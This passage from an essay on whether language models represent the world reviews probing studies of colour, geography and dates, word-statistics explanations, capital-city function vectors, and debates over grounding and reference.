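In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (2021), Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, including Søgaard, looked for such a match in colour words. They gave three language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, short texts that mentioned colours such as violet, turquoise and olive. They then compared the models' patterns of activity with the colours' positions in CIELAB, a three-dimensional coordinate system in which similar-looking colours lie close together. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar patterns, and the match was modest but statistically significant. The researchers thought a complete match unlikely because many things besides perception affect how people use colour words.

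Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for representations of location and date in the Llama-2 models. They collected place names with their coordinates, and the names of people and artworks, along with news headlines, with their dates. They ran each name or headline through the models and recorded the activity at its last token. They left the language models unchanged and trained linear probes to predict the coordinates or date from this activity. The table gives the probes' *R*² on names and headlines that were not in their training data. *R*² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

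| Names | Number of names | Smallest model (7 billion weights) | Largest model (70 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

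Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could score well even if the model recorded only which country a place is in. The probe could learn to turn "in France" into the coordinates of the middle of France, so all the geography would be in the probe. To test for this, they trained probes on every country but one and tested them on the missing one. They measured error as the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to a place's true location than its own predicted location was. Random guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was missing from the probe's training data.

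The probes tended to place the country left out of their training data in the right direction but at the wrong location. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself has something like coordinates. They acknowledge that the model might instead sort places into groups at several levels, including groups that cross national borders.

### What the words alone give away

Williams describes two ways a match like this could be incidental. It could arise by chance, or as a by-product, because the model's states might match patterns in how people use words, and those patterns might in turn match the world. Chance is a poor explanation for good scores on thousands of new names. The by-product explanation is a serious alternative, and research from 2026 has strengthened it.

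Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated part of the study with static word vectors. A static vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, calculated from which other words occur near it in a large collection of text. Barenholtz averaged the vectors of the words in each name, so no network processed the name. Probes trained on these averages scored 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates worldwide and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death. The names of eastern places had vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and the names of western places had vectors closer to those of "ucla" and "purdue", two American universities. Together, such associations carry a good deal of information about longitude, even though none of these words states one.

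The smallest Llama-2 model did clearly better, scoring 0.87 for coordinates and 0.78 for year of death. Most of its advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Guessing the average position of places in the correct country would score about 0.96. Within countries, the probe's predictions correlated only weakly with real positions, at 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. Barenholtz also tried static vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which differ for two towns with the same name. These scored 0.79 for coordinates, but their median error was about 2,450 kilometres, compared with 760 for Llama-2 on the same places.

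One of Barenholtz's results shows that Llama-2 does carry some information about where places lie within a country. Barenholtz removed from the model's activity everything that a place's country could predict, then trained a new probe on what remained. This probe ordered places within a country better than the original probe had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe presumably made little use of this information because differences between countries account for nearly all the variation in position.

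The evidence for a map of New York is much weaker. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reports that the spelling of a name alone is enough to score 0.33 on New York, close to the largest model's 0.36 and above the smallest model's 0.22. This gives little reason to think that Llama-2 has the kind of detailed city map that Gurnee and Tegmark suggested large enough models might form. The evidence is stronger for the dates of songs, films and books, where the probes achieved at least three-quarters of the possible improvement over a simple baseline.

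Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics produce such orderly shapes. They observe that how often two months occur together in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year, and they prove that word vectors learned from statistics with this pattern will arrange the months in a circle.

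Four words for seasons are enough to illustrate this. Suppose that each word has an association of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the seasons next to it and 0.1 with the opposite season. A word-vector method looks for vectors whose products reproduce these numbers. Once we subtract the average association, which is the same for every season, two dimensions capture 95 per cent of the pattern:

- winter: (0.67, 0)
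- spring: (0, 0.67)
- summer: (−0.67, 0)
- autumn: (0, −0.67)

The seasons lie on a circle in calendar order, although nobody supplied a calendar. Karkada and colleagues found a similar circle for months in large language models, and matching patterns for historical years and American states. The circle of months still appears in word vectors when the data about which months occur together are removed, because many other words are seasonal. For example, "ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", which helps place both months on the circle.

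This explanation of how a model's states come to match the calendar doesn't depend on how the model uses the match. It also traces the word statistics back to the world, since people write about skiing in December because of the snow. The model's states can therefore carry information about the seasons, as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. To represent the seasons, the model would also have to use those states for something that depends on the seasons.

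### The step from a country to its capital

Williams first asks whether anything in a language model is sensitive to relations among its states. The main evidence comes from a 2024 study by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick. They gave models the capital of France as a single example, then asked for the capital of Poland. Partway through the layers, the model's state would have produced the output "Poland". Certain layers then added a particular vector to that state, and the output became "Warsaw".

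The researchers added this vector to the model's state in other prompts. The model then output "Beijing" where it would otherwise have output "China", and "Mogadishu" instead of "Somalia". But the vector had no effect in 37 per cent of cases, and it often moved the right city up the list of likely next words without putting it first. The method failed less often for some other relations, such as the one between a verb and its past tense.

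Adding the same vector therefore takes the model from its states for many countries to its states for their capitals, and its output depends on the resulting state. Williams suggests that the model might work out the offset from "France" to "Paris" in the worked example and then apply it to "Poland". Its processing would then be sensitive to a relation between two states, whereas the experiments show only that adding a fixed vector often works. Researchers could test this suggestion by slightly shifting the state for "Paris" while leaving the state for "France" unchanged. If the model copies the offset, its state for the answer about Poland should shift by the same amount.

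Even a clear result would not show what the offset represents. It might correspond to the relation between a country and its capital, or to the relation between the country's name and the word people usually write for its capital.

### If Poland moved its capital

Williams separates these possibilities by imagining that Poland officially moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków. The news has hardly spread, so most people still write that the capital is Warsaw, and nobody has retrained the model. When asked for the capital, the model outputs "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name capitals, but succeeded if its task is to produce the most likely next word.

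Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to determine its task. In the first stage of training, a language model predicts the next token of an existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights according to how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the text contains a falsehood, the model does better by predicting it. This training reinforces probable continuations, so it reinforces true ones only to the extent that people write them.

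Many models then go through a second stage of training, in which people compare pairs of responses and choose the better one, for instance the more helpful or honest one. Engineers train another network to predict these choices and use its ratings to reward the language model. At this stage, people can reject an answer *because* it is false. Williams concludes that a model trained this way can have the task of giving true answers, and that the answer "Warsaw" would then be a mistake.

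The difference between Poland and texts about Poland resembles the difference between a fly and its image in the frog's eye. The frog needs the fly itself, but a next-word predictor does not depend on Poland in the same way. If every text about Poland had been part of a novel about an invented country, the first stage of training would have been exactly the same.

Human feedback doesn't close the gap completely. Raters who haven't heard about Kraków will also prefer "Warsaw", so a sceptic could say that the model's states are about what raters believe. This is less convincing when raters check answers against the facts, because the facts then affect which answer they prefer. How often they check is an empirical question, and the answer probably varies by subject. Most raters already have an opinion about the capital of France but would have to look up the population of a small town.

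Inferring what a model does from its training objective alone is also a mistake, which Millière and Buckner (2026) call the "redescription fallacy" in *The Philosophy of Language Models*. Othello-GPT was trained only to predict moves, but it does so by keeping a record of the board. Williams agrees that a model trained only to predict the next word might work similarly. To continue an essay by someone who is bad at geography, it might start from Poland's real capital and then deviate from it. Or it might go straight from the word "Poland" to the words that usually follow, without any step that has the function of matching the real geography.

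### Pulling the map and the text apart

Williams proposes an experiment to decide between these two mechanisms, using cases where the facts and the word statistics differ. Writers may well mention Australia together with Sydney more often than with Canberra, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja. Researchers could adjust a model's states to match the real pairs of countries and capitals more closely, and separately adjust them to match the common pairs of words more closely. The change that improved the model's performance more would indicate which match the model relies on. Performance here means the probability the model gives to the actual text if it was trained only on next words, or how often its answers are right if it was trained on human feedback.

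Nobody has run this experiment in full. Yida Chen and colleagues came close in 2023 with two models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the models' activity, then pushed the activity towards or away from the correct coordinates. Pushing it away made the models much worse at completing sentences that gave a city's country, while pushing it towards the correct coordinates helped only a little.

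Williams has two reservations. Neither model was trained on human feedback, so the researchers should have scored the answers by how probable they were rather than by whether they were true. They also altered only the match with the map, not the match with word statistics, so they could not compare the two. Barenholtz's results strengthen the second reservation, because pushing away from Poland's coordinates probably also pushes away from the vocabulary that goes with Polish places. The answers should therefore get worse under either mechanism.

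Millière and Buckner describe a useful way to test what caused a model's error. Suppose a model places a Polish town in Slovakia. Researchers could use a probe to check whether a Slovak location can also be decoded from the model's internal state, then correct that state and repeat the question. If the answer changed to Poland, the original state would have caused the error. But they point out that this test works only once a theory has supplied a standard of correctness, so it could not by itself show whether the state was wrong about the town or about how people use its name.

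Williams concludes that models trained only on text may represent parts of the real world, calling this a "live empirical possibility". In the version published in *Mind & Language*, Williams adds that making the case requires ruling out "more deflationary" contents, such as contents about words.

For a model trained only to predict the next word, the minimal content of the state for a Polish town is something like "people use this name as they use the names of Polish places". This content is enough to explain good predictions, and it can be false. If a text is about Paris, Texas, and the model's state groups the name with French cities, the state misrepresents how the text uses the name, and the model will predict the wrong words. For a model trained on human feedback, "this town is in Poland" is a plausible candidate for the content, because raters may reject an answer that puts the town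 elsewhere. Including exact coordinates in the content would go beyond the evidence for either model. A reason to include them would be that small changes to the state also changed the model's answers about which of two obscure Polish towns is further north.

### Structure without use

*Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) presents results that seem to support a much stronger claim than Williams's, namely that relations inside a network can fix what its parts represent, regardless of how they are used. Lässig is mainly interested in consciousness. Somebody can read the same string of bits as a picture or a sound, but an experience of a red square doesn't seem to depend on an outside reader for its content.

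Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits. Each network had ten output neurons, one for each digit. Lässig then shuffled these neurons and tried to work out which was which from the relations among them, measured by how similar their incoming weights were. The method tried all 3,628,800 orders and chose the one that best fitted a reference pattern. It identified every neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, a technique that randomly switches off some units during training. In networks trained without dropout, it identified 38 per cent of the neurons correctly, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

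Lässig chooses one relation in advance, which avoids the simplest version of Newman's objection, that for any structure, some relation will give a collection that structure. But the reference pattern came from five other networks whose neurons Lässig had already labelled. The relations show that a neuron has the same position as the "7" neuron in those networks, and the labels connect that position with sevens. If ten letters of another alphabet happened to resemble one another in the same pattern, the method would label their neurons as digits.

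Lässig acknowledges that the method assumes a context, such as the kind of data the network learned from, but suggests that a decoder could infer the context too. A trained decoder could tell with 99.8 per cent accuracy whether a dropout network had learned digits or pictures of clothing. But that decoder also learned from labelled examples, and it only had to choose between two options. Some structures are ambiguous even when the decoder has labelled examples. With only two output neurons, Lässig's method does no better than chance, because the first neuron is exactly as similar to the second as the second is to the first.

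As with distances in Othello-GPT's activation space, these similarities can change without affecting what a network does. Suppose two output neurons receive weights of (1, 1) and (1, −1) from two hidden units. Lässig's measure, the cosine of the angle between the two sets of weights, gives a similarity of 0. Making the second hidden unit ten times as active and dividing its outgoing weights by ten changes the weights to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1). This raises the similarity to 0.98, but both neurons respond to every image exactly as before.

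Lässig's networks recognised digits about equally well whether or not they were trained with dropout, although the relations were far easier to decode in one group than in the other. If the networks' success doesn't depend on these relations, they aren't exploiting them, and the result doesn't support the idea that the octopus could learn about coconuts from structure alone.

### Other routes to the world

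The octopus thought experiment resembles an earlier puzzle, which Stevan Harnad published in 1990. Nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because every definition leads only to more words. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) raise the same puzzle for networks that compute with vectors in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish five kinds of grounding and consider "referential grounding", the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, the most basic. On their account, a state has this connection only if it carries information about the thing, perhaps through a long and indirect chain, and has a suitable history of selection.

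On their view, language models can meet both conditions. Coconuts affect what people write, which in turn affects the model. Training on human preferences can then favour states that track the world, because those states help the model to give accurate answers. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Williams about the importance of feedback, but they rely on information rather than structure. Williams sees a difficulty with relying on information, because people often write about coconuts that are absent, long gone or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. The word may still be a good source of information about coconuts in general, such as the fact that they grow on palms. Coelho Mollo and Millière also stress that a state can have content without the system having a mind, understanding language or being conscious.

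Cojocariu (2026) objects in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?* that every account of grounding only adds another description, whereas grounding, if it is real, is not a relation within language. But a description can be correct about something outside language, such as digestion, so an account of grounding can be too.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident than Williams. They take five conditions from different theories of representation: inner states should carry information about the world, cause the system's behaviour, support familiar patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. They argue that language models meet all five, so the choice of theory matters less than it seems.

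However, some of their evidence for different conditions comes from different systems and subjects. Othello-GPT is their main example for the condition on information, while studies of colour and direction words support the condition on structure. To show that a model represents Poland, one would want a single state that met several of the conditions with Poland as its content. The disagreement is also about the condition on selection, because training certainly selects some inner states over others but may select them for predicting words.

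A related debate is about whether the words a model produces mean or refer to anything. According to Saul Kripke, a speaker with false beliefs about a city can still refer to it by name, because the speaker's use of the name belongs to a chain that leads back to the city's naming. Millière and Buckner report that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen extend this idea to language models, whose words could refer to things if the models count as members of a linguistic community. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, which models cannot plausibly have. Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the model's inner states might not represent anything beyond text, just as a photocopier can print a sentence about Warsaw without having any state that represents the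 city.

### Cameras, tools and robots

Williams's argument is about models that process and produce only text, but many current systems can also act. One of Williams's examples is SayCan, a robot that uses a language model to follow instructions. If someone tells it about a spilled drink, it can break the job into steps, find a sponge, go to the spill and wipe it up. If the robot goes to the wrong table, it has failed at its task, even if the words its language model produced were probable. Williams counts ACT-1, a model that takes actions in a web browser, as an intermediate case.

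Millière and Buckner think that neither a camera nor a body is necessary or sufficient for a model to represent the world, and that a suitable history of learning matters instead. A model that learns to predict the captions of photographs receives information from a camera, but its training still rewards it for matching text. If engineers install an unchanged language model in a kitchen robot, the robot has a job to do, but the kitchen hasn't yet shaped any of the model's states. That changes once the engineers train the model on the robot's successes and failures, or keep this model rather than another because it succeeds at a task such as finding a sponge.

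The octopus could go through a similar change without leaving the water. Suppose the islander asks it where to look for coconuts and drops a fish into the sea whenever the advice turns out to be good. The octopus would still never have seen a coconut, but whether it got a fish would now depend on where the coconuts were.
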